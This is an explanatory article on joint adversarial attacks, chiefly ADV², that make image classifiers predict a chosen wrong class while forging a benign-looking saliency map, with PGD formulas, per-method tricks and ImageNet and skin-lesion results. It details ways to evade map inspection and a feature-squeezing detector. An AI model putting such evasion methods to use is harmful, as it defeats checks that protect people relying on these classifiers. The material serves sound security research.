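# Adversarial attacks that fool both image classifiers and their saliency maps

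## Image classifiers, saliency maps and what it means to fool both

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which parts mattered most to the classifier's answer. Some attacks use a single change to the pixels to both flip the answer and control what the saliency map looks like. These attacks matter because people had proposed inspecting saliency maps to catch manipulated images, and an attacker who controls the map can defeat the inspection.

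### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. ImageNet, the photo collection that researchers use for most of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, among them many breeds of dog. The network receives an image as a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A typical input of 224 by 224 pixels comes to about 150,000 numbers. From these the network computes a score $S_c$ for every class $c$, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

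$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Anyone who has its parameters can calculate the derivative of any class's score with respect to any pixel, which is how much the score would change per unit of a tiny change to that pixel. Attackers use these derivatives to find damaging changes to the image, and one of the earliest kinds of saliency map shows them as a picture.

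### Adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign $x + r$ to $l$ while keeping every pixel in the valid range from 0 to 1. For every network and image they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. In one series of photographs, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet classified every altered picture as an ostrich.

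The direction of the change explains this, rather than its size. The same team added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Their adversarial changes were about a sixteenth as strong, and the network under attack got none right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. They argued that changes too faint to notice, made to a hundred thousand numbers and all pushing the same way, add up to a large shift in the score. The problem persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a picture of a panda that a network names correctly until someone alters it imperceptibly.

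### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The attacker first fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the most that any single pixel value may move. When the aim is a particular wrong class $c_t$, each step has the form

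$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)}\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x^{(i)}), c_t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_\circ$ is the benign (unmodified) image, and $x^{(i)}$ is the attacker's version after $i$ steps. The loss $\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}$ measures how far the classifier $f$ is from predicting class $c_t$; a common choice is the negative logarithm of that class's probability. The gradient of the loss has one entry per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the image to the allowed set $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)$, which contains all images that differ from the benign one by at most $\varepsilon$ in every pixel value.

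With a budget of this kind, the projection simply clips each pixel value to the allowed range. For example, a pixel might start at 0.500, with a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 1/255, or about 0.004. If every gradient step brightens the pixel, its value reaches about 0.527 after seven steps. The eighth step would take it just past the limit of 0.531, so the projection sets it to 0.531.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer reverses the sign to increase the loss for the correct class instead. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single such step, of size $\varepsilon$.

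PGD can get stuck at a local optimum, so it might miss a much stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, drawn from two datasets of very small pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Five images can't prove that, but PGD is plainly strong enough against ordinary networks. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.031, about eight of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. It made the classifier ResNet-50 predict a randomly chosen wrong class every time, with essentially full confidence.

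### Saliency maps

A classifier can label an image correctly for a bad reason. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could score perfectly on polar bears by detecting the snow and ignoring the bear. A saliency map should reveal this, because it scores how much each pixel or region mattered to the prediction. Dabkowski and Gal describe this as showing where the classifier "looks". An explanation method, which many papers call an interpreter, is any procedure $g$ that takes an image $x$ and a classifier $f$ and produces such a map, $m = g(x; f)$.

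Part of an image can "matter" to a classifier in several senses, and Dabkowski and Gal concede that there is no single obvious measure of a saliency map's quality. Zhang and colleagues sorted the methods for producing these maps into four families and attacked one representative of each.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents Grad, which rates each pixel by the magnitude of the class score's gradient with respect to that pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels. A pixel therefore counts as important if changing it slightly would change the class score a lot.

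Class activation mapping (CAM) builds a saliency map from the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) weights each grid by how much it counts towards the class, adds the grids together and stretches the sum to the size of the image.

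Real-time saliency (RTS) is a second network that Dabkowski and Gal trained to predict the saliency map in one pass, at more than a hundred images a second. The training favours small, smooth regions that are enough for the classifier to recognise the class, and whose removal stops it from doing so.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduces MASK, which needs no separately trained model. For each new image, MASK searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, sharply lowers the probability of the class. The search ran for 300 steps in the paper's experiments.

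### Why maps looked like a safeguard

If an attacker makes a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a truck, the saliency map may well look strange, because the photograph contains no truck to highlight. A person or program checking the map might notice.

Fong and Vedaldi trained a separate network to tell the saliency maps of clean images from those of adversarial images. They made the adversarial images using an existing gradient attack with a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels. With 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, the detector was 93.6% accurate on MASK maps, well above its accuracy on other kinds of map. Blurring the region that MASK marked in an adversarial image restored the clean image's label in about 41% of cases.

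Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in all four families. They measured the average absolute difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the map of each PGD image and the map of its benign original. On ResNet-50, the difference was 0.10 for Grad, 0.22 for both CAM and RTS, and 0.28 for MASK. In the samples they show, the PGD maps are easy to pick out by eye.

That last comparison makes the safeguard look somewhat better than it is. An inspector normally has only the suspicious image, with no benign copy for comparison, and must decide whether its map looks wrong on its own. Fong and Vedaldi's detector did meet this harder condition. But neither experiment's attack took the map into account, and the map changed only as a side effect. The 93.6% detection rate therefore doesn't show how often the detector would catch an attacker who tries to evade it.

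### Four possible outcomes

A small change to an image can alter the prediction or leave it alone, and the same goes for the map.

| | Map stays close to the benign map | Map changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction stays the same** | Stable behaviour, no attack or a failed one | Attack on the explanation alone |
| **Prediction changes** | Map-preserving attack | Ordinary attack such as PGD, or a joint attack with a freely chosen map |

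A user would hope for stability in both respects. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point, whatever form the explanation takes.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed how badly maps could fail that test. They kept the prediction and attacked the map. Writing $I(x)$ for the map and $D$ for a measure of how much two maps differ, they looked for the change $\delta$ that solves

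$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x), I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x+\delta) = f(x)$$

The perturbation must stay within the budget, and the image must keep its original label. The algorithm is essentially PGD with a different goal. It takes 300 signed gradient steps that push the saliency map away from the original, clipping the perturbation whenever a step exceeds the budget. Among the resulting images that still get the original label, it keeps the one whose map has changed most. The attacker can choose how to measure this change, for example by how much importance the highest-ranked pixels lose or how far the map's centre of mass shifts. A targeted version increases the importance of a region chosen in advance.

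They tested the first two of these on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, against simple gradients and two related methods. Every image kept its predicted label and the confidence barely changed, but the saliency maps changed drastically. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted version moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck with a budget of 8 brightness levels. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one, was the hardest method to disturb but was still vulnerable.

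As a baseline, random noise at the same budget as the attack left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after the noise was added. The map kept its overall shape, so a person might not care, but an automatic check that compared top-ranked pixels would flag harmless noise.

An attacker can change the saliency map because the classifier's score is a curved function of the image. To a first approximation, the gradient at the altered image differs from the gradient at the original by $H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so no change to the image alters the map. In a deep network the gradient can change direction sharply over a short distance while the label stays the same. For the simplest nonlinear model, Ghorbani and colleagues found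 that the change that most disturbs the map is also the one that most disturbs the prediction. In deeper networks these two changes point in different directions, so an attacker can alter the map or the prediction without altering the other.

A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at a given image both before and after the attack. The map changes because the sensitivity itself changes abruptly. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a doctor who reads the map as the reason for a diagnosis. In February 2019, *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) listed the robustness of saliency maps among the field's common myths.

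An attack on the map alone does not change the classifier's prediction, and an ordinary attack on the prediction leaves traces in the map. A joint attack targets both. In ADV², a joint attack introduced by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker picks a target class and a target map. If the target map is the benign image's own, the attack is map-preserving. This version bears most directly on the safeguard, because the inspector sees the map that the untouched image would have given. The target can also be a different map, such as a patch in a random position or a map borrowed from another photograph. The map then changes along with the prediction, as it does under PGD, but the attacker chooses how it changes.

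An unchanged saliency map suggests an attack only when the new class would need evidence from a different part of the image. Zhou and colleagues show CAM maps of a single photograph in which the map for "dome" highlights the rounded top of a building and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part, so a change from one class to the other should move the highlighted region. But if an attacker changes the predicted class from one dog breed to another, the dog's head is a sensible region to highlight in both cases.

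### What the attacker knows

The basic joint attack assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and parameters of both the classifier and the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues call this a "conservative and realistic assumption" because someone who can only query a classifier may train a substitute and build a substitute explanation method on top of it. The assumption is conservative, since a safeguard that stops a fully informed attacker should also stop a less informed one. They needed more support for calling it realistic, because they left attacks through such substitutes to later work. Success under white-box access shows that a perturbation with the desired effect exists within the budget, but not that an outsider could find it.

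The attacker knows the classifier's parameters and the explanation method but can change only the image's pixels. Tampering with the model is a different threat. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) studies a form of it called "passive fooling", in which someone trains a network to produce misleading maps while its predictions stay accurate.

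## How one attack targets the prediction and the saliency map together

ADV² is projected gradient descent with a second term in its loss. Zhang and colleagues posted the attack online in 2018 and published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020. Later joint attacks have built on its formula. In *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022) kept the objective in an attack that concentrates its changes on the edges in an image. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a joint loss of this kind a "natural baseline" in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, which deals with signals such as heart recordings.

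### The objective

The attacker picks a target class $c_t$ and a target map $m_t$. Ideally they would find the smallest change to the benign image $x_\circ$ that achieves both exactly:

$$\min_x \; \Delta(x, x_\circ) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = c_t, \quad g(x; f) = m_t$$

Here $\Delta$ measures the size of the change, $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is the explanation method. Both conditions depend on the pixels in a highly nonlinear way, which makes the problem impractical to solve in this form. Zhang and colleagues therefore turned the conditions into penalties and the size of the change into a constraint:

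$$\min_x \; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f(x), c_t\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{int}}\big(g(x; f), m_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(x, x_\circ) \le \varepsilon$$

In the standard version the three parts are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{prd}} = -\log f_{c_t}(x), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{int}} = \|g(x; f) - m_t\|_2^2, \qquad \Delta = \|x - x_\circ\|_\infty$$

The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability, as in ordinary PGD. The map loss is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the current map and the target map $m_t$. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the map loss relative to the prediction loss. In a map-preserving attack, $m_t$ is the benign image's map, $g(x_\circ; f)$.

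After this change of form, an image can minimise the combined loss and still get a class the attacker didn't want or match the target map only roughly, so the attacker has to check both afterwards. The loss also has no term that favours changes smaller than $\varepsilon$.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used almost the same loss to attack the explanation alone. They kept the squared distance to a target map, but replaced the prediction loss with a penalty for any change in the classifier's output. In one example, the altered photograph's saliency map contains the words "this explanation was manipulated". In tests on 100 randomly selected images for each of six explanation methods, the predicted class never changed. An attacker can therefore control a map in great detail when the prediction doesn't change, but ADV² has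 to control the map while also changing the prediction to a chosen wrong class.

### One iteration

Suppose the attack has reached an image $x^{(i)}$. The attacker runs the classifier on it and reads off the probability of the target class. If that is 0.2, the prediction loss is about 1.6. The attacker then runs the explanation method on the same image and computes the map loss. Back-propagation, the standard algorithm for finding derivatives in a neural network, gives the gradient of each loss with respect to every pixel value. The attacker adds the two gradients, with the map's multiplied by $\lambda$, and takes a signed step:

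$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)}\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell_{\mathrm{prd}} + \lambda \nabla_x \ell_{\mathrm{int}}\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel value to the budget, exactly as in PGD, and the next iteration starts from the result.

The attack uses only the sign of the weighted sum of the two gradients, so where they have opposite signs at a pixel, the one with the larger weighted magnitude sets the direction of the step. For example, brightening one pixel might lower the prediction loss at a rate of 0.8 and raise the map loss at a rate of 50. With $\lambda = 0.007$, the map loss's weighted rate is 0.35, which is less than 0.8, so the attack brightens the pixel by one step. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the weighted rate is 1.0, so the attack darkens the pixel by the same amount.

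If $\lambda$ is too small, the prediction gradient determines the update at almost every pixel, so the attack reduces to ordinary PGD and nothing controls how the saliency map changes with the predicted class. If $\lambda$ is too large, the map term dominates. In a map-preserving attack, the benign image already has zero map loss, so this term keeps the image close to its starting point and the prediction doesn't change.

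The right weight for the map loss depends on the explanation method. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used 0.007 for Grad and 0.204 for CAM. These weights are small partly because the map loss is a sum over pixels. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores, so an average squared difference of 0.01 adds up to about 500. Multiplying by 0.007 reduces this to about 3.5, which is still much larger than the prediction loss of 0.01 at 99% confidence.

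Starting the joint steps from the benign image proved inefficient. The search was much faster when it first ran a fixed number of ordinary PGD steps, for example 400, and only then added the map term. The ordinary steps quickly reach images that the classifier gets wrong, and the joint steps search among such images for one with the desired map.

Wang and colleagues argue that the two terms conflict more as the input grows. They analyse a single signed step of size $\varepsilon$ that follows the prediction loss alone. Such a step changes nearly every input value. Under their technical assumptions, the total saliency outside the region $\Omega$ that the attacker wants to highlight is then, on average, at least

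$$k\,\varepsilon\,(d - |\Omega|)$$

where $d$ is the number of input values and $k$ is a constant that does not depend on $d$. The map term would have to cancel small amounts of stray saliency in a very large number of places. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but the theorem covers one step of the prediction loss and not the joint loss itself. ADV² produced close matches on images with about 150,000 values.

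The update needs the derivative of the saliency map with respect to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues found that applying the formula directly often failed, for reasons that varied with the explanation method.

### Grad: a map with no usable slope

A Grad map is a gradient, $m = |\partial f_c(x)/\partial x|$, so the attacker must differentiate a second time to find how the map responds to a change in the image. For most image classifiers, this second derivative is zero.

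The cause is the ReLU, the function that such networks apply between layers, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, so the space of images divides into regions where the gradient of each class score is constant. Within a region, a tiny change to the image leaves the Grad map unchanged, but the map jumps when the image crosses into another region. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this through the ReLU's second derivative, which is ill-defined at zero but can be treated as a Dirac delta, a spike that is zero everywhere except at that point.

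Grad maps can thus be fragile but still hard to steer. The slope of the class scores changes only at the creases, and an optimiser that computes derivatives at individual points practically never lands on one. Zhang and colleagues describe the matrix of second derivatives as all zeros. That is strictly true of the class scores, but they define Grad on the class probability, and the softmax adds some curvature. In practice, they still found that the map gradient gave the search little information.

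Their remedy is to replace the ReLU's gradient during back-propagation with a smooth stand-in:

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2 + \tau}} & z < 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2 + \tau}} & z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The true ReLU gradient is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. With $\tau = 10^{-4}$, the stand-in gives about 0.02 at $z = -0.05$ and about 0.98 at $z = 0.05$, so it is a close approximation except very near zero, and its two pieces don't meet at zero. Unlike the true gradient, it has a positive slope on both sides of zero, so the attacker can calculate which way to move each pixel to bring the map closer to its target. In the paper's tests, this function did much better than the sigmoid (another smooth approximation) or the unmodified ReLU gradient.

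Dombrowski and colleagues met the same obstacle and swapped every ReLU for a softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. After the optimisation they put the finished image through the original ReLU network. This check is essential, because an image that fools only a smoothed copy of the network would be no use to an attacker. Their maps still closely resembled the targets.

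The attack on Grad needed one more adjustment because the classifier sometimes reached a probability of 1 for the target class, which made the gradient of the prediction loss vanish and stalled the search for a good map. Zhang and colleagues fixed this with label smoothing. They replace the target probability of 1 with a value drawn at random between $1-\rho$ and 1, and spread the remainder evenly over the other classes. They reduce $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.01 as the attack proceeds. The loss is now lowest when the probability is slightly below 1, so minimizing it no longer pushes the probability all the way to 1.

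They expect the same approach to extend to other methods based on back-propagation. These include SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer. Dombrowski and colleagues did control LRP maps in their experiments, but they held the prediction constant.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

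CAM poses no such problem. Its map for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer,

$$m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j]$$

where $a_k[i,j]$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_{k,c}$ is that feature map's weight for the class. The weights are constants. The feature maps depend on the image through the ordinary layers of the network, and one round of back-propagation gives their derivatives. The basic update works as it stands.

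Grad-CAM, a popular variant of CAM, calculates the weights from gradients instead of taking them from the final layer. The derivatives of these weights with respect to the pixels are zero almost everywhere, for the same reason as in Grad. But the feature maps still change with the pixels, and this was enough for the attack to work. Zhang and colleagues report 100% success against Grad-CAM. The attacked maps differed from the benign maps by an average absolute difference of 0.07 per pixel, compared with 0.22 for ordinary PGD.

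In December 2018, a second group, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, published a joint attack on the prediction and its Grad-CAM map in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*. The attack uses a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, in which the attacker can set the pixels to any value. An ordinary adversarial patch changes the prediction, but the Grad-CAM map for the wrong class highlights the patch. To prevent this, they added a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for the share of the map's total that falls on the patch.

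Hiding the patch from the saliency map made the attack succeed less often. On 50,000 ImageNet images and the classifier VGG19, ordinary patches produced the randomly chosen target class 99.98% of the time, and 76% of the map's total lay on the patch. With the penalty, the share on the patch dropped to 7%, and success dropped to 77.88%. Success fell less on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, where the hidden patches produced the target class 90.3% and 93.6% of the time. Hiding a patch is difficult because the entire cause of the wrong prediction sits in one corner, which the map must not highlight. An ADV² attacker can spread the cause over the whole image but may change each pixel only slightly.

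### RTS: a second network to fool

Once trained, the RTS network does not use the classifier. Its ResNet encoder extracts features from the image, and a masking model turns these features into a saliency map. Although everything is differentiable, the basic update often failed to find good adversarial images.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the encoder. It plays a large part in shaping the map, and the masking model's output alone gives the search too little guidance. They therefore add a third loss,

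$$\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\big(\mathrm{enc}(x), \mathrm{enc}(c_t)\big)$$

which measures the difference between the encoder's output for the current image and its output for the target class. Fooling the classifier does not automatically fool the encoder, so the attacker works on both, and on the final map as well.

### MASK: an optimisation inside an optimisation

MASK is the hardest case to set up, because each of its maps is the result of a separate search. In simplified form, the result is

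$$m_*(x) = \arg\min_{0 \le m \le 1} \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x) = f_c\big(\phi(x; m)\big) + \mu\,\|1 - m\|_1$$

The operator $\phi$ leaves a pixel unchanged where $m$ is 1 and obscures it where $m$ is 0. The term with weight $\mu$ keeps the obscured area small.

An attack on MASK is therefore a bilevel problem. The outer problem is to choose the image $x$, and the inner one is the search that MASK would run on that image:

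$$\min_x \; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f(x), c_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{int}}\big(m_*(x), m_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_*(x) = \arg\min_m \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x)$$

An exact solution would require a complete MASK search after every small change to the image. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a running estimate $m$ of the map and alternate between two updates:

1. Hold the image fixed and improve $m$ by gradient descent on $\ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x)$.
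2. Hold $m$ fixed and change the image to reduce the attack's loss, evaluated at the map that MASK would reach after one more step, $m - \xi \nabla_m \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x)$, where $\xi$ is a step size.

The method needs the lookahead in the image update. If the attacker used the current estimate $m$ instead, the map loss would compare two fixed maps, and its gradient with respect to the image would be zero. The map one step ahead depends on the image because the image enters $\nabla_m \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x)$.

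The lookahead is also an approximation to the exact gradient. At the end of a complete MASK search, $\nabla_m \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m_*(x); x) = 0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $x$ shows how the final map responds to the image:

$$\frac{\partial m_*}{\partial x} = -\big(\nabla_m^2 \ell_{\mathrm{map}}\big)^{-1} \nabla^2_{mx}\, \ell_{\mathrm{map}}$$

Calculating the inverse matrix takes a lot of computation when the mask has many entries. Differentiating the lookahead map gives $-\xi\,\nabla^2_{mx}\,\ell_{\mathrm{map}}$, the same expression with the inverse replaced by the number $\xi$. The derivation assumes that $\ell_{\mathrm{map}}$ is smooth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't smooth for a real network, so the derivation is a reason to consider the method reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it works.

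Several refinements keep the procedure stable. Each update of the map estimate, and each lookahead, uses four gradient steps instead of one. The estimate can drift away from the map that MASK would produce, so every 50 iterations the attacker runs MASK in full on the current image and resets the estimate to its output. The attacker also splits the image update into two steps, first reducing the prediction loss and then the map loss. For the second step, they use a binary search to find the largest step that keeps the target class's probability above a threshold. This threshold does most of the balancing that $\lambda$ does in the other methods.

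When Abdukhamidov and colleagues ran ADV² against ResNet-50, the attack took about 9 seconds per image for RTS, 15 for CAM, 33 for Grad and 189 for MASK. On DenseNet-169, the MASK attack took 340 seconds.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested map-preserving attacks on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, which label about 77% and 78% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. As in their PGD test, they used 1,000 correctly classified images per classifier, a random wrong class as each target and a budget of 0.031. The attacks ran for about a thousand iterations with a step size of 1/255.

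| Explanation method | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, DenseNet-169 | Map distance on ResNet-50, PGD → ADV² | Map distance on DenseNet-169, PGD → ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 100% | 100% | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.31 → 0.04 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.26 → 0.02 |

Targeting the saliency map as well as the prediction barely lowered the attack's success rate in changing the prediction. The attack failed only in some cases with MASK, and the average probability of the target class was at least 0.98 in every test. Both classifiers are convolutional networks from 2015 to 2017, so these rates are not direct evidence about newer designs.

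Zhang and colleagues report that the map distance is more than 60% below PGD's for every explanation method. Their table clearly supports this for CAM, MASK and RTS. The claim is overstated for Grad, where the rounded figures give a reduction of 60% on ResNet-50 and about 55% on DenseNet-169.

They also measured IoU, the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either. After they applied a cut-off to decide which pixels count as highlighted, the average IoU with the benign map was above 0.5 for all four methods. On ResNet-50, the joint attack reached 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 for ordinary PGD.

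The researchers count a map as plausible if its IoU exceeds 0.5, a convention from object detection. This test is fairly lenient, since two highlighted areas of equal size with an IoU of 0.5 share only two thirds of their pixels. At 0.65 they share just under four fifths, and at 0.93 about 96%. The RTS maps are therefore near copies, while a MASK map that passes can still differ visibly at the margins. In the sample images, the ADV² maps look the same as the benign ones, but this is the researchers' own judgement and was not tested with independent viewers.

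Grad was the hardest method to imitate. It had the lowest IoU of the four, and its map distance improved least over PGD. Grad maps differ little by this measure even after plain PGD, so Grad's distance of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for MASK, does not mean it was easier to imitate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack needs the gradient to change the prediction, and a Grad map displays that same gradient, so it is difficult to change the prediction without disturbing the map. They develop the idea mathematically for integrated gradients, a related method.

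Some checks can still detect an adversarial image that has a convincing saliency map. Feature squeezing is a detector that compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for a simplified copy, such as a slightly blurred one. On ResNet-50, feature squeezing with a 3-by-3 smoothing filter caught 97.3% of PGD images, 98.6% of the ADV² images aimed at MASK and 99.0% of those aimed at RTS. Zhang and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards similar predictions for the image and its smoothed copy. Detection fell to 16.5% for the MASK attack and 3.4% for RTS. The maps hardly changed, with the IoU going from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS.

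### A rerun with weaker results for the maps

Abdukhamidov and colleagues ran the original ADV² code as a baseline for their edge-based attack. They used the same budget and step size on 1,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that resembles ImageNet. Every attack again changed the prediction, but on ResNet-50 the classifier was less confident and the maps were further from the benign ones.

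| Explanation method | Target-class probability, original | Target-class probability, rerun | Map distance, original | Map distance, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| CAM | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| MASK | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| RTS | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

As a control, the same paper also lists the distances for images that the attacker built against a different explanation method. Targeting the right method clearly helps with CAM, where the distance is 0.06, compared with about 0.25 or more for images built against the other methods. It helps only slightly with Grad. With MASK, images built against MASK itself had a distance of 0.55, which is better than the 0.58 and 0.63 for images built against Grad and RTS but worse than the 0.52 for images built against CAM. With RTS there is no clear benefit, since all four distances lie between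 0.09 and 0.10.

The number of iterations may partly explain the difference. The paper on the rerun mentions 300, while the original experiments used 800 to 1,200, although it also describes its settings as identical to those of ADV². The two groups may also have scaled the MASK maps differently, since every MASK distance in the rerun is above 0.5. The change of prediction is easy to reproduce, but the close match of the maps appears to depend on details of the set-up, at least for MASK and RTS.

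Abdukhamidov and colleagues also looked at individual failures of both their own attack and ADV². Some images had a benign saliency map scattered over the whole picture, which neither attack could reproduce. Others lay close to the boundary between two classes, where a small perturbation could shift the highlighted area to a different object.

### Skin lesions

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a task from the ISIC 2018 challenge, a public competition to classify photographs of skin lesions into seven disease categories. They attacked a high-ranking ResNet-based entry that had a class-weighted accuracy of 82.27% on held-out images.

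The attack worked well across all four explanation methods, with an IoU with the benign map above 0.62 for each. Compared with PGD, ADV² reduced the map distance by more than 60% for every method: from 0.19 to 0.06 for Grad, 0.25 to 0.06 for CAM, 0.23 to 0.08 for MASK and 0.15 to 0.02 for RTS.

As with the dog breeds, an unchanged map does little to reveal the attack, because a map that highlights the lesion would look reasonable next to any of the seven diagnoses. However, the experiment measured only how similar the maps were and did not involve doctors.

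### Warping the image instead of changing pixel values

ADV² doesn't have to be built on PGD. StAdv, an attack that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, leaves the colours of an image alone and moves its contents around slightly. The attacker chooses a small displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$ for every pixel of the new image, and each pixel takes its value from the displaced position in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the four nearest ones:

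$$\tilde{x}_p = \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(u,v)} x_q\,\big(1 - |u - u_q|\big)\big(1 - |v - v_q|\big)$$

Here $(u,v)$ is the displaced position and $\mathcal{N}(u,v)$ is the set of its four neighbours. The formula is differentiable, so the attacker can optimise the displacements by gradient descent. A second loss, $\ell_{\mathrm{flow}}$, penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently, which keeps the distortion smooth.

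A limit on pixel values is a poor measure of such a change. For example, a pixel of brightness 0.2 may have a right-hand neighbour of brightness 0.8. If the pixel takes its value from a point only 0.3 pixels to the right, its new brightness is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38$. That change of 0.18 is almost six times the budget of 0.031. In an area of uniform colour, the same displacement changes nothing. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that the largest displacements were near the edges of objects.

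People barely notice the warping. In an online study, 93 participants saw an original image and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then chose the more realistic one. They picked the warped version in 47% of 2,740 judgements; guessing would give 50%. The attack also got past some defences designed for changes to pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, 49% of warped images fooled a ResNet trained on PGD images, compared with 23% of images made with the fast gradient sign method.

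Plain StAdv changes the saliency map as well as the prediction. Xiao and colleagues warped a photograph of a bicycle so that the classifier Inception-v3 labelled it a goldfish, a dog or a cat. The CAM saliency map of the original photograph highlighted the bicycle, but the maps of the warped versions highlighted quite different regions, depending on the target class.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added their map loss to StAdv's objective. Writing $r$ for the field of displacements and $x_r$ for the warped image, they minimise

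$$\min_r \; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f(x_r), c_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{int}}\big(g(x_r; f), m_t\big) + \tau\,\ell_{\mathrm{flow}}(r)$$

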